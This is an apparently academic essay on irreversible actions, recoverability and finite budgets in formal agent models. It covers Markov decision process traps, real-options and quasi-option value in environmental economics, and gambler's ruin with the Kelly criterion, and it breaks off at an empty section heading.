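# Irreversible Action, Recoverability and Finite Resources in Formal Models of Agents

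## What makes an action reversible or recoverable

Formal models of agents are mathematical descriptions of something that makes one choice after another, such as a robot, a gambler, a firm, a government or a computer program. Economists, decision theorists and computer scientists use them to work out which choices are best, how an agent can learn to make them, and what behaviour to expect. Every such model includes assumptions about whether the agent can undo its actions, make up a loss later, or run out of something it needs. These assumptions are often unstated, but they make a large difference to what the agent should do. An agent that can always undo its actions may try everything once and learn from the results, while one that cannot may do better to wait, ask someone, or leave certain things alone.

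The everyday word "irreversible" is too loose to settle which actions are reversible. Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word in writing on sustainable development, and asked whether each only describes a change or also judges it. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, pointed out that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time flows one way. In a formal model, whether a change can be reversed depends on what the description of the world includes. No change can be fully reversed if the description includes the date, but most can if it includes only the positions of the furniture.

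### States, actions and rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at every step. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the current state must include anything from the past that still matters. If the agent has a limited supply of money or fuel, for example, the state must include how much is left. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each of several actions, in every state.

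When rewards continue indefinitely, a modeller needs a way to combine them. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) compares the two usual methods. The average criterion takes the mean reward per step over an ever longer run, so a temporary gain or loss does not affect the result. The discounted criterion multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, and adds up the results. An agent with γ near 1 is patient, meaning that it gives later rewards nearly as much weight as immediate ones. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one when γ = 0.9, and about 90% as much when γ = 0.99.

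A small workshop makes all this concrete. It has a hall, two rooms and an "off" state, and every move succeeds with certainty.

| Where the agent is | What it can do next |
|---|---|
| Hall | stay, go to room A, go to room B, or enter "off" |
| Room A | stay, or go back to the hall |
| Room B | stay, or go back to the hall |
| Off | nothing; it remains off forever |

In the restart variant, an operator may switch the agent on again. At each step in "off", the agent returns to the hall with probability p, so it waits 1/p steps on average. Setting p to zero gives the original workshop. The layout does not specify rewards, and the same layout can be safe or dangerous depending on what they are.

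### Getting there and getting back

A state is reachable from another if some policy has a nonzero chance of leading there. In the workshop, room B is reachable from room A through the hall. An action is irreversible if the agent can no longer reach the earlier state after taking it. The only irreversible action in the workshop is entering "off", which is called an absorbing or terminal state because no action leaves it.

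A trap is a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which the best value it can achieve is lower than before it entered. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every step in room A and nothing anywhere else. Then "off" is a trap, because the best average reward drops from 1 to 0. If the agent instead earns 1 for every step in "off", the same absorbing state is not a trap. A trap can also contain several states. With reward only in room A, two connected cellar rooms behind a door that opens only from the hall side form a trap, even though the agent can move between them for ever. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives about the smallest possible example, called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward for ever, another leads to low reward for ever, and nothing leads back.

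A small risk of absorption at each step can become a large risk over a long run. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) gives the chance of avoiding the absorbing region for t steps as the product (1 − ε₀)(1 − ε₁)…(1 − εₜ₋₁), where each ε is the chance of falling in at that step. At a constant risk of one in a thousand, an agent has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand steps, and the chance goes to zero as the run gets longer. The paper concludes that agents without resets inevitably get absorbed whenever they cannot avoid the hazard completely. This is a little too strong, because it follows if the risk stays above some fixed positive level but not if the agent reduces the risk fast enough. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product approaches one half, so the agent has an even chance of never falling in.

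Researchers classify MDPs by which states the agent can return to. In a communicating MDP, every state is reachable from every other under some policy. The hall and the two rooms form a communicating MDP if the agent cannot reach "off", and so does the restart variant with any p above zero. A weakly communicating MDP can also include states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. A loading bay that opens into the hall would be such a state if the door locked behind the agent and the agent could not stay in the bay. If it could stay, some policy would keep it there forever, and the MDP would not be weakly communicating. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces communicating MDPs to Bather in 1973 and weakly communicating MDPs to Platzman in 1977.

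The general class of MDPs, in which some states may be impossible to return to, is called multichain. The original workshop is an example. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that the word also has a stricter sense, which requires that at least one policy produce two or more separate sets of states in which the agent can circulate forever. Even the bricked-up workshop is multichain in this sense, since a policy of always staying put keeps the agent in A if it starts in A and in B if it starts in B. The loose sense is the useful one for irreversibility, because what happens under that one policy has no bearing on whether the agent could go back.

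*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) states that the best achievable average reward is the same from every starting state in a weakly communicating MDP, but can differ between regions in a multichain MDP. The agent that leaves the loading bay therefore loses no achievable average reward, even though it cannot return. A modeller who assumes that an MDP is communicating or weakly communicating has ruled out traps, in the sense of states from which the best achievable average reward is lower.

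Discounting implicitly adds an absorbing state. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that a discounted sum of rewards with factor γ equals, in expectation, an undiscounted sum in a world where the agent has a 1 − γ chance at every step of entering a terminal state with no reward. A model with γ = 0.99 in which the agent can reverse every move is thus equivalent to one with a 1% chance per step that everything stops permanently. Because this chance is the same in every state and under every action, it can represent an engine that fails at random, but not the workshop's "off" state, which the agent enters or avoids by its own choice.

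### Cream in coffee, and the long way round

We can ask of any action whether the agent can restore the earlier state, whether it can regain the value it lost, and how much time or material either would take. These questions are easy to confuse because their answers agree in the most obvious cases. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that crashes. The car is wrecked, and no later driving, however good, makes up for the crash.

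An action can be impossible to undo without reducing the long-run reward still available to the agent. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) gives the example of stirring cream into coffee, an irreversible change that people want. Dai therefore compares the long-run reward available before and after the change, rather than looking at the state itself. Learning theorists have made this condition exact. The change is harmless only because of the drinker's preferences. For someone who cannot digest milk and will never get another cup, the same transition is a trap.

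Dai also points out that reversibility depends on the agent's abilities. Breaking a glass is irreversible for somebody who has only glue, even though classical physics would allow the pieces to come together again, sometimes only with a great deal of work. Whether a change is irreversible therefore depends on which actions the model gives the agent, so a child may be unable to undo a break that a glassblower can.

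A learner doesn't need to be able to restore the exact state. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, call this requirement "unnecessarily strong", since the agent only needs to be able to get back to high rewards from wherever it has ended up. A mistake is therefore recoverable if the agent can still make up the lost value later, even if it cannot restore the earlier state.

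In the opposite case, an action can be undone completely but may still lose value. Suppose a driver earns 1 per step while parked at the depot, and turns by mistake onto a ring road that takes 100 steps to bring her back. The state is then fully restored. By the average criterion the mistake is recoverable and she has lost nothing, because 100 missing units don't change the average over an infinite run. By the discounted criterion with γ = 0.99, staying put was worth 100 and the detour is worth about 37, so she has lost nearly two-thirds of the value. I see no way to say whether such a mistake is recoverable without first specifying how rewards add up, and papers that use different criteria will give different answers even if they model the road in the same way.

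*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) examines how much it costs to undo an action. Its example is a program that shops on somebody's behalf. Every action costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Undoing the addition of an item to the cart costs 1, since the program either removes the item or, if it has sold out, searches again. Undoing an order costs 3 if the parcel has not shipped, since the program can cancel, search again and refill the cart. If the parcel has shipped, the program has to return the item instead of cancelling, which brings the total to 12.

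Even 12 is enough only if the item does not sell out again while the program is putting it back in the cart. Under the usual assumption that an action repeated forever eventually produces each of its possible outcomes, the program is certain to succeed at some point, but the total cost of its attempts has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish a way back that is possible at low cost from one that is guaranteed within a known maximum cost. They suggest that a program ask a human before taking any action that lacks an acceptable guarantee.

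Reversibility can also be graded by time. *Learning to Undo* (2025) scores an action by how often the agent returns to the earlier state within K steps. This is easy to measure, but an action that always takes K + 1 steps to undo scores zero, the same as one that can never be undone. The score also records only whether the agent did go back, so a perfectly reversible action will score as irreversible if the agent prefers the new state and stays there.

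The restart variant of the workshop shows how much the loss from being "off" depends on whether the agent can recover. Suppose again that the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in room A, with γ = 0.99. Being in the hall is worth 99, because the agent can walk to A and stay there. If "off" is permanent, being off is worth 0, so the loss is 99. If the agent instead restarts in the hall with probability p = 0.1 at each step, the value V of being off satisfies V = γ[p × 99 + (1 − p)V]. This gives a V of about 90 and a loss of about 9. As γ approaches 1, the loss from a permanent "off" grows without limit, whereas the loss with restarts approaches 1/p, here 10, which is the reward the agent misses while waiting to restart.

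### When the budget runs down

So far the agent could walk between the hall and the rooms as often as it liked. Suppose instead that each walk uses one unit of battery, staying put uses none, and the battery can't be recharged. The charge now affects what the agent can do next, so the state has to include it. The agent starts in the hall with three units and walks to A and back. It is in the hall again, but with one unit left, and no policy can return it to the state of being in the hall with three. Each walk was therefore an irreversible action, even though the movement itself was physically reversible.

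Whether this does harm depends on how much charge is left. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in room A but enters B by mistake. If it had three units of charge in the hall, it can walk back through the hall to A, where it arrives with an empty battery but receives the reward at every step from then on. If it had two, its battery runs out when it gets back to the hall, and it is stuck there. The same mistake is therefore recoverable with three units and unrecoverable with two, although the floor plan is the same.

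*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) sets up its agents this way. They are language models that work through tasks over many turns, with a limit on the text they generate, the calls they make to other software, or the steps they take. The remaining budget b follows the rule bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cost, and the cost is never negative, so the budget never rises. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also makes the budget part of the state, so a state can be feasible with one budget and infeasible with a smaller one. A clock is a budget that falls by one at every step whatever the agent does, which expresses Sunstein's remark about the flow of time as an MDP.

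The modeller must separately choose what happens when the budget runs out. *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs* (2023) makes the states with no money left absorbing, which means the agent can never leave them. Lamb and colleagues mostly let their agents overspend during training and penalise it with a lower reward, so that the agents can learn from the overrun.

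*Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes* (Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues, 2020) studies agents with a resource that can be replenished, such as electric vehicles, whose battery has a fixed capacity and refills completely at certain "reload" states. In one example, with a capacity of 20, the agent has to head for its target when it holds at least 10 units and go to recharge when it holds fewer, even from the same location. A policy based only on location cannot do this. Treating every combination of location and charge as a separate state solves the problem but makes the model much larger. Three rooms and a battery of a million units, for example, give more than three million states. Blahoudek and colleagues avoid this by storing only the charge levels at which the best action changes.

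Adding a charger to the workshop's hall removes the irreversibility. The agent leaves with three units of charge, reaches a room with two, and always has enough to return and recharge. The obstacle to going back is therefore a supply that nothing refills, or a charger farther away than the remaining charge will carry the agent, not a small battery in itself.

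## The view that irreversibility matters because we will learn more

The agent in the workshop knew from the start what each room was worth. A planner deciding whether to clear a wood for a building usually doesn't know what each is worth, and may learn only later that the wood was worth more. Economists built their main account of irreversibility on this situation. In their view, an irreversible action has a hidden disadvantage because the agent will know more later but will be unable to act on it.

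Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about environmental costs should, in certain important cases, reduce the net benefit a planner expects from the activity causing them. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain value with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome.

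### Develop now or wait

Suppose the owner of a wild site can develop it in the first period, in the second, or never. Development is irreversible and yields 10 in each period the site is developed. Leaving the site wild yields nothing in the first period and either 36 or 0 in the second, with equal chance.

If the owner will learn nothing before her second choice, she should develop now, because that gives her 20, while leaving the site wild throughout gives her 18 on average. If she will find out what the wild site is worth before she chooses again, she should wait. She will then keep the site wild if it is worth 36 and get 10 by developing it if it is worth 0, so waiting is worth half of 36 plus half of 10, which is 23.

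The quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to the value of waiting, here 23 − 18 = 5. It equals E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D]), where W is the second-period value of the wild site, D is that of the developed site, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that this is never negative, because an owner who chooses after seeing the facts can always make the choice she would have made without them. The proof does not assume risk aversion. Fisher explains that "quasi" was meant to avoid confusion with an older "option value", which depends on risk aversion and can be negative.

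The advantage of waiting also depends on the development being irreversible. If the owner could undo it free of charge, she could collect 10 now and still make the informed choice worth 23 later.

| What the owner can do | Develop now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Learns nothing, cannot undo | 20 | 18 |
| Learns before second choice, cannot undo | 20 | 23 |
| Learns before second choice, can undo free | 33 | 23 |

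If undoing the development costs c, and c is below 26, the owner will undo it only if the wild site turns out to be worth 36. Developing now is then worth 33 − c/2. Waiting is better once c exceeds 20, so the owner does better to wait even when the development can be reversed for 22, just as when it is permanent.

An expected-value maximiser thus needs no special aversion to irreversible actions. She only has to include in her calculation her later choices and what she will know when she makes them. A separate penalty would count the same loss twice. Suppose the chance that the wild site is worth 36 is only one in four. Waiting is then worth 16.5 and developing is still worth 20, so she should develop. If she also subtracted 5 from the value of developing because it is irreversible, she would wait and lose 3.5 on average.

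How much the owner expects to learn also matters. According to Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), an investor should go ahead only when deferring costs more than the information gained by waiting is expected to be worth. In the original example, deferring costs 2, the difference between 20 and 18. Suppose the owner will get a survey that is correct with probability r, whatever the truth is. If r is 0.7, the survey is worthless, because even after a bad report the wild site is worth 10.8 on average and she would still keep it. The survey begins to affect her choice when r exceeds about 0.72, but it justifies waiting only when r exceeds five-sixths.

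### Investment as an option

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought this reasoning to a wide audience of business economists in 1994. They likened an investment opportunity to a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm uses up its option when it invests. Economists call the study of such opportunities "real options".

Fisher sets out their simplest model, in which a firm can build a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose the factory costs 1,000, a widget sells for 100 this year, and from next year the price will be either 150 or 50 permanently, with equal chance. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth 1,100 today, so building now brings an expected profit of 100. If the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price rises, for a profit of 650 at that point. Waiting is therefore worth half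 of 650, discounted by one year, or about 295, so the firm should wait even though building now has a positive expected profit. If it could resell the factory next year for the full 1,000, before making that year's widget, building now would be worth about 305, which is more than waiting.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that Dixit and Pindyck's option value differs from quasi-option value, although Fisher had argued that the two are equivalent. Quasi-option value measures what learning adds if the agent waits. Dixit and Pindyck's value measures how much better off the agent is with the chance to wait and learn than if it had to act now or never. For the owner of the wild site, the best choice is worth 20 without the chance to wait and 23 with it, so Dixit and Pindyck's value is 3, while the quasi-option value is 5.

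By Traeger's rules, a positive Dixit-Pindyck value is enough to show that the agent should wait, but a positive quasi-option value is not. In the version with a one-in-four chance of 36, the quasi-option value rises to 6.5, yet the owner should develop at once. She must add what she would gain from being able to develop later without learning anything (here 1) and compare the total, 7.5, with what she would gain by developing now rather than never (here 11).

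### When more learning favours commitment

Economists use the term "irreversibility effect" for an agent keeping more flexibility because it expects to learn more. If the choice is all or nothing, as in the examples so far, the effect follows almost immediately. Epstein (1980) gives the short proof in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Information can only raise the value of waiting, and it cannot change the value of an action that leaves nothing more to decide. So if waiting is best when the agent expects to learn little, it is still best when the agent expects to learn more.

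Most decisions are matters of degree, such as how much land to pave or how much money to spend, and Epstein's main theorem covers these. Let x be the size of the first decision, and let J(x, b) be the best value the agent can expect afterwards if it holds beliefs b when it makes the second decision. The marginal value of x is how much J rises when x rises slightly. Better information never lowers the best x if this marginal value is a convex function of the beliefs, and never raises it if the function is concave. This is because better information spreads out the beliefs the agent may end up with, and spreading out the inputs of a convex function never lowers its average. If the marginal value is neither convex nor concave, better information can raise or lower the best x, depending on what the information is.

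In one of Epstein's applications, a planner can turn farmland into highway but not back again. Expecting better information leads her to pave less land at first, but only if the information could distinguish situations in which she would later pave more from situations in which she would wish she had paved less. Information that only distinguishes between situations of the same kind does not affect her first decision.

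Saving provides a counterexample. A consumer divides her wealth between three periods and cannot reverse her spending. The return on what she saves in the second period is uncertain, but she may learn about it before deciding how much to save then. Epstein finds that the effect of expecting this information on her first-period spending depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly an extra unit of spending loses its value to her as she spends more. If it is below 1, she spends less at first, which leaves her more to invest when she knows more about the return. If it is exactly 1, expecting information makes no difference, and if it is above 1, she spends more at first.

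For example, take a consumer with wealth of 100 and relative risk aversion of 2, who does not discount the future and earns no interest in the first period. Savings carried into the third period either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal chance. She saves about 71.1 in the first period if she will not learn the return before her second decision, and about 70.3 if she will. Knowing the return will let her divide her savings better between the later periods, so she can save slightly less now, which leaves her with slightly less flexibility.

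Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, examined whether risk aversion itself was responsible. In Epstein's model, one number sets both how much the consumer dislikes risk and how evenly she wants to spend over time. They separated the two and compared the best first-period savings under perfect learning and under no learning. Savings could fall with learning only when the consumer was unwilling to shift spending between periods, whatever her attitude to risk. They consider this case somewhat special, because the usual way to value an investment is to add up its discounted benefits. That is reasonable for a firm choosing among projects, but less so for a household or a country that needs something to live on in every period.

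Narain and colleagues also defend the effect in a case where Epstein found no clear direction. A firm must order machinery before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers after learning more. Better information sometimes makes the firm order more machinery and sometimes less, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. Narain and colleagues reply that the more flexible order is also sometimes the larger one and sometimes the smaller, if flexibility means the range of output the firm can produce later. On this definition the effect holds in both cases. The defence is fair, but it makes the effect less useful as advice, because the firm must analyse its whole production process to find out which order is more flexible.

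De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, gives a more direct test. An agent that expects better information maximises the same quantity as one that does not, plus the value of the extra information, which depends on the first decision. If that value always falls as the agent commits more, the agent that expects the information will commit less than the one that does not. This condition holds for the owner's site, since the information is worth 5 to her if she waits and nothing if she develops. De Lara concludes that only a restricted class of preferences guarantees this result for every possible signal. This is compatible with Narain and colleagues' claim that the effect "holds widely", because they are asking about typical economic models.

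Both options may also be irreversible. De Lara cites several economists who make this point about climate policy, where emissions may do permanent damage but money spent on cutting them can't be recovered either. In the site example, suppose the owner could preserve the wild land only by signing a contract that forbids development forever. Preserving would then be worth 18 however much she later learned, so she should develop. An argument from learning has to compare what each option rules out, including the cautious option.

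The prospect of learning can even be a reason to take a small irreversible step, if the agent must act to learn. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anybody develops the land. Suppose instead that the owner learns what the wild site is worth only by developing a tenth of it, and that all values are proportional to area. The developed tenth yields 2 over the two periods, and the informed choice about the rest is worth nine-tenths of 23, or 20.7. The total of 22.7 is more than the owner would get from developing everything (20) or leaving everything alone (18).

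### Not knowing what you will want

The agent can be uncertain about what it will want later, as well as about the world. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies a person who first chooses a set of options, often called a menu, and later picks one. If she already knew what she would want, a menu would be worth as much as its best item. Kreps allows her to prefer a menu with both steak and salad to a menu with only one of them.

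Kreps assumes that the agent ranks menus consistently and adds two conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. And if adding an item to a menu makes no difference to her, adding it must still make no difference after the menu has grown in other ways. Someone violates the second condition if she has no use for soup when steak and salad are available but values it once fish is also available. Kreps proves that anyone who meets these requirements ranks menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes, worked out which item she would pick under each, and added up the values of those picks. The value of menu A is then the sum over tastes s of max U(x, s), where x ranges over the items in A.

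Suppose that with one taste she values steak at 10 and salad at 4, that with the other she values steak at 2 and salad at 8, and that the two tastes are equally likely. Each dish alone is worth 6 on average, but the menu with both is worth 9, the average of her best choice under each taste. The quasi-option value has the same form, since it also comes from being able to choose after learning more. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), a Columbia University report, argues that uncertainty about future preferences can give a powerful reason to conserve, and that under certain conditions it has the same effect as lowering the discount rate on future benefits.

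Kreps derives the list of future tastes from the preference for flexibility, so the list may not correspond to anything the person has in mind. The list is also not unique, because doubling all the values under one taste and halving its probability leaves every ranking of menus the same. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, obtain an essentially unique set of future tastes by letting the person choose among a richer collection of menus. They also let her prefer a smaller menu in some cases, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant that serves no dessert. For the dieter, removing dessert is an improvement even if she cannot get it back, so rationality does not require keeping every option open.

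### An incomplete list, or too little time

The calculation for the wild site needed a list of outcomes and their probabilities, so an owner who cannot make such a list cannot compute the 23. Kreps's result helps a little, because it does not require the agent to write down a list. Nehring (1999) accordingly interprets a preference for flexibility as a response to unforeseen contingencies that the agent expects to arise. She knows that something may come up, though perhaps not what, and behaves as if she had a list.

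This shows that her caution can be consistent. But Kreps's theorem takes her preferences over menus as given, so she cannot use it to decide how cautious to be, such as whether to give up 10 now to keep the site wild.

She may also be unaware that her list is incomplete. Ahn and Sarver (2013) use people's choices among menus, together with their later choices from those menus, to identify when an agent has completely overlooked tastes she turns out to have. Such an agent puts no value on options that matter only under those tastes. Suppose the owner thinks the wild site will be worth either 8 or 0, because she has never heard of the rare plant that could make it worth 36. Development is better in both cases she considers, so she calculates a quasi-option value of zero and builds. Her calculation is correct for her list, but the value of waiting comes entirely from outcomes that would change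 her decision, and she has left out the only one.

An unlisted possibility could also favour development, such as a valuable mineral under the wood. This does not cancel out the possibility of a discovery that favours preservation, because an owner who has waited can respond to either discovery, while one who has built can respond only to the mineral. There is therefore some reason to wait beyond what the listed outcomes justify, and a modest penalty on irreversible actions may be a sensible way to account for it. The theory does not set the size of that penalty, and too large a penalty leads the owner to turn down the better project.

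The argument also holds only if the agent is still there when the information arrives. The OECD, in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, treats the opportunity to learn as a third requirement alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Suppose the owner has a chance s of surviving to the second period and cares about nothing after her death. Developing now is worth 10 + 10s and waiting is worth 23s, so she should wait only if s is above 10/13, or about 77%. The same threshold applies to the discount factor γ, so an impatient owner with γ below about 0.77 should also develop at once.

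The answer changes if she cares about what happens to the site after she dies. If her heirs value it as she does but will learn nothing, waiting is worth 18 + 5s, and she should wait if s is above 40%. If they will learn what she would have learned, her own survival makes no difference. The answer can therefore depend on whether the agent in the model is a person, a family or a government.

Waiting can prevent the agent from surviving. An owner who needs the first 10 to pay a debt, and will lose the site if she cannot pay, gains nothing from an informed choice next period. In other cases, the irreversible action may destroy the agent. The expected-value calculation can include either danger by assigning a value to what the agent would lose, but it then treats that loss like any other of the same size.

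## The view that finite resources make avoiding ruin the first rule

Suppose a coin comes up heads with probability 0.6 and a bet on heads pays even money, so a stake of 1 returns 1.2 on average. An agent that maximises expected money should bet as much as it can on heads every time. But if its money reaches zero, it can't place the next bet. This is ruin, the exhaustion of a resource the agent needs to continue. Many people who study repeated bets conclude that an agent should first make sure it can keep playing, and only then compare average returns.

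### How often a favourable game ends badly

A gambler stakes one unit on each toss and wins with probability 0.6. The chance that she is ever one unit poorer than when she started is r. With probability 0.4 she loses the first toss and is already one unit down. Otherwise she is one unit up and must fall by two units, which has probability r² because each one-unit fall has probability r. So r = 0.4 + 0.6r², which has solutions 1 and 2/3. If r were 1, she would be certain to fall by one unit from every level, and so to fall without limit. That is impossible because she gains 0.2 units per toss on average, so r = 2/3.

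To go broke from k units, the gambler has to reach k new lows, each one unit below the last. Each further fall has a 2/3 chance of ever happening, so the probability of ruin is (2/3)^k. That is about 67% if she starts with one unit, 13% with five and 1.7% with ten. More generally, if she wins each bet with probability p above one half and loses with probability q = 1 − p, the probability of ruin is (q/p)^k. If the coin is fair or unfavourable, she is certain to go broke eventually.

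Small stakes therefore make ruin unlikely, but they also make little use of the bettor's advantage. *The Kelly Criterion*, a Stanford University web page, describes someone who starts with $100 and bets $1 on this coin 300 times. She almost never goes broke, and she gains $60 on average. If she instead bets a fifth of her current money each time, her median result is about $42,000.

### Staking everything or staking a fifth

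The next table compares stakes over ten tosses, with starting wealth set to 1.

| Share staked each time | Average final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of ending with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6.2 | 0 | 99.4% |
| Half | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| One fifth | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 |

A gambler who stakes everything on each toss ends with nothing unless she wins all ten. That happens about 0.6% of the time and leaves her with 1,024 times her starting money, which accounts for the whole average of 6.2 times.

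The figure of one fifth comes from Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. Kelly, an engineer, imagined a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire, and showed that the fastest growth of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the wire carries information. If she stakes a fraction f each time, then after W wins and L losses she has (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L times her starting money. Over many tosses about 60% are wins, so the logarithm of her wealth grows per toss by

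G(f) = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f).

The derivative is zero when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. The Kelly fraction for any even-money bet is p − q, and betting that fraction here produces growth of about 2% per toss.

G falls back to zero when f is about 39%. If a gambler always stakes more than that, like the gambler who stakes half, her wealth shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, even though she wins most tosses. So in a model with perfectly divisible money, an agent can lose nearly everything without ever entering the absorbing state.

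### The case for long-run growth

Kelly proved that, with probability one, his gambler eventually gets ahead of any gambler who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stays ahead. He said that her reason for using logarithms has "nothing to do with the value function" she attaches to money. Logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them.

Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, extended the comparison to gamblers who vary their stakes according to past results. When the target fortune is large enough, Kelly's rule has a shorter expected time to reach it than any essentially different strategy. If a gambler's strategy doesn't come to resemble Kelly's over time, the ratio of that gambler's fortune to the Kelly bettor's shrinks toward zero. Thorp (2006), who worked out the mathematics of card counting in blackjack, recalls using the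 rule in actual play.

The physicist Ole Peters makes a more ambitious version of the argument. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time, along one history, equals its average over all possible histories at one moment. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) uses a bet on a fair coin that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Expected wealth rises by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% per toss. After 100 tosses, expected wealth is about 131 times the starting amount, but median wealth is only about 0.5% of it.

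Peters objects that the expected value averages over copies of the gambler, whose winnings she can't collect. This is a good objection to staking everything on the 0.6 coin. If a thousand gamblers did so for ten tosses and agreed to share their winnings, they could expect about six of them to win every toss, leaving each gambler with about 6.2 times her original money, but a gambler alone will almost certainly end up with nothing.

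Peters recommends maximising the growth rate that suits the way wealth changes. That means maximising expected log wealth when gains and losses are proportional to wealth, and the expected change in wealth when they are fixed sums. The same person will look cautious in the first setting and bold in the second without any change in her psychology.

However, the fixed-sum version protects against ruin only if the modeller adds a barrier at zero. For a gambler with five units, staking five units per toss instead of one raises the expected gain per toss from 0.2 units to 1, but it also raises her chance of eventual ruin from 13% to 67%.

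Peters cites an experiment in Copenhagen as evidence that people do adjust in this way. Each participant made 312 choices between gambles for fixed sums and 312 between gambles for fractions of their wealth, starting each set with about $150. All of them behaved more cautiously when fractions were at stake. According to Peters, expected utility theory predicts no change, because a person's utility function should be the same in both settings.

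I think this prediction is too strict. Consider a person with log utility for her final wealth who has 300 more coin tosses ahead, each of which wins her $40 or loses her $30. She expects to gain about $1,500 from them, so a $30 loss now is small by comparison. If each toss instead changes her wealth by a percentage, losing 20% now leaves her with 20% less at the end than she would otherwise have had, whatever the later tosses bring. She too will therefore look bolder when the stakes are fixed sums.

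### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but denied that it settles what anyone should do. *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* grants that the Kelly bettor is "virtually certain" to end up richer over a long enough sequence. It doesn't follow that, for someone whose utility isn't logarithmic, the rule is best over any finite number of bets, or even that it becomes approximately best as the number grows. *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (Samuelson, 1979) repeats the argument almost entirely in words of one syllable.

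The two standards can differ widely, as with the 0.6 coin. An agent with utility −1/w, where w is her wealth, has a relative risk aversion of 2 and does best to stake about 10%. If she stakes 20%, as Kelly's rule prescribes, the expected value of 1/w doesn't change, since 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. She is therefore indifferent between following Kelly's rule and not betting, however many times she plays. With a 10% stake, she values a hundred tosses as much as a certain 2.8-fold increase in wealth.

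An agent whose utility is the square root of wealth stakes about 38% of it on each toss, which yields almost no long-run growth. An agent who cares only about expected money stakes everything on each toss, for any fixed number of tosses.

A strategy can win almost surely and still be a poor choice, because the growth rate becomes predictable while wealth does not. The standard deviation of the Kelly bettor's growth per toss is about 2 percentage points after 100 tosses and 0.2 after 10,000. But a deviation of 0.2 points per toss over 10,000 tosses multiplies or divides her wealth by more than 400 million. An agent who minds the bad cases enough will pay to avoid them, however rare they become.

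Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, agrees that Samuelson is right in theory and illustrates the danger of Kelly betting with a simulation. A bettor starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage. In 1,000 runs with full Kelly stakes, the median final wealth was 17,269 and the money grew more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, but the worst run ended with 18. With half those stakes, the median was 8,043 and the worst result was 145. Ziemba defends the Kelly rule as a practical guide for long series of good bets, often with stakes of half the Kelly amount or less.

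Ziemba also quotes Harry Markowitz's reply that the log rule is asymptotically optimal for an investor who values the growth rate achieved rather than the final sum. Markowitz is right, but he concedes much of Samuelson's point by making the rule depend on what the investor values.

Avoiding ruin is less controversial than maximising growth. The agents with utilities √w, log w and −1/w disagree about how much to stake on this coin, but only the agent with linear utility ever stakes everything. So the advice to avoid ruin suits many attitudes to risk, provided that stakes are divisible. Under log utility the advice has no exceptions, because log 0 is minus infinity. An agent with log utility would turn down any prize that came with a one-in-a-billion chance of zero wealth, and few people act like that.

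### Peters and the economists

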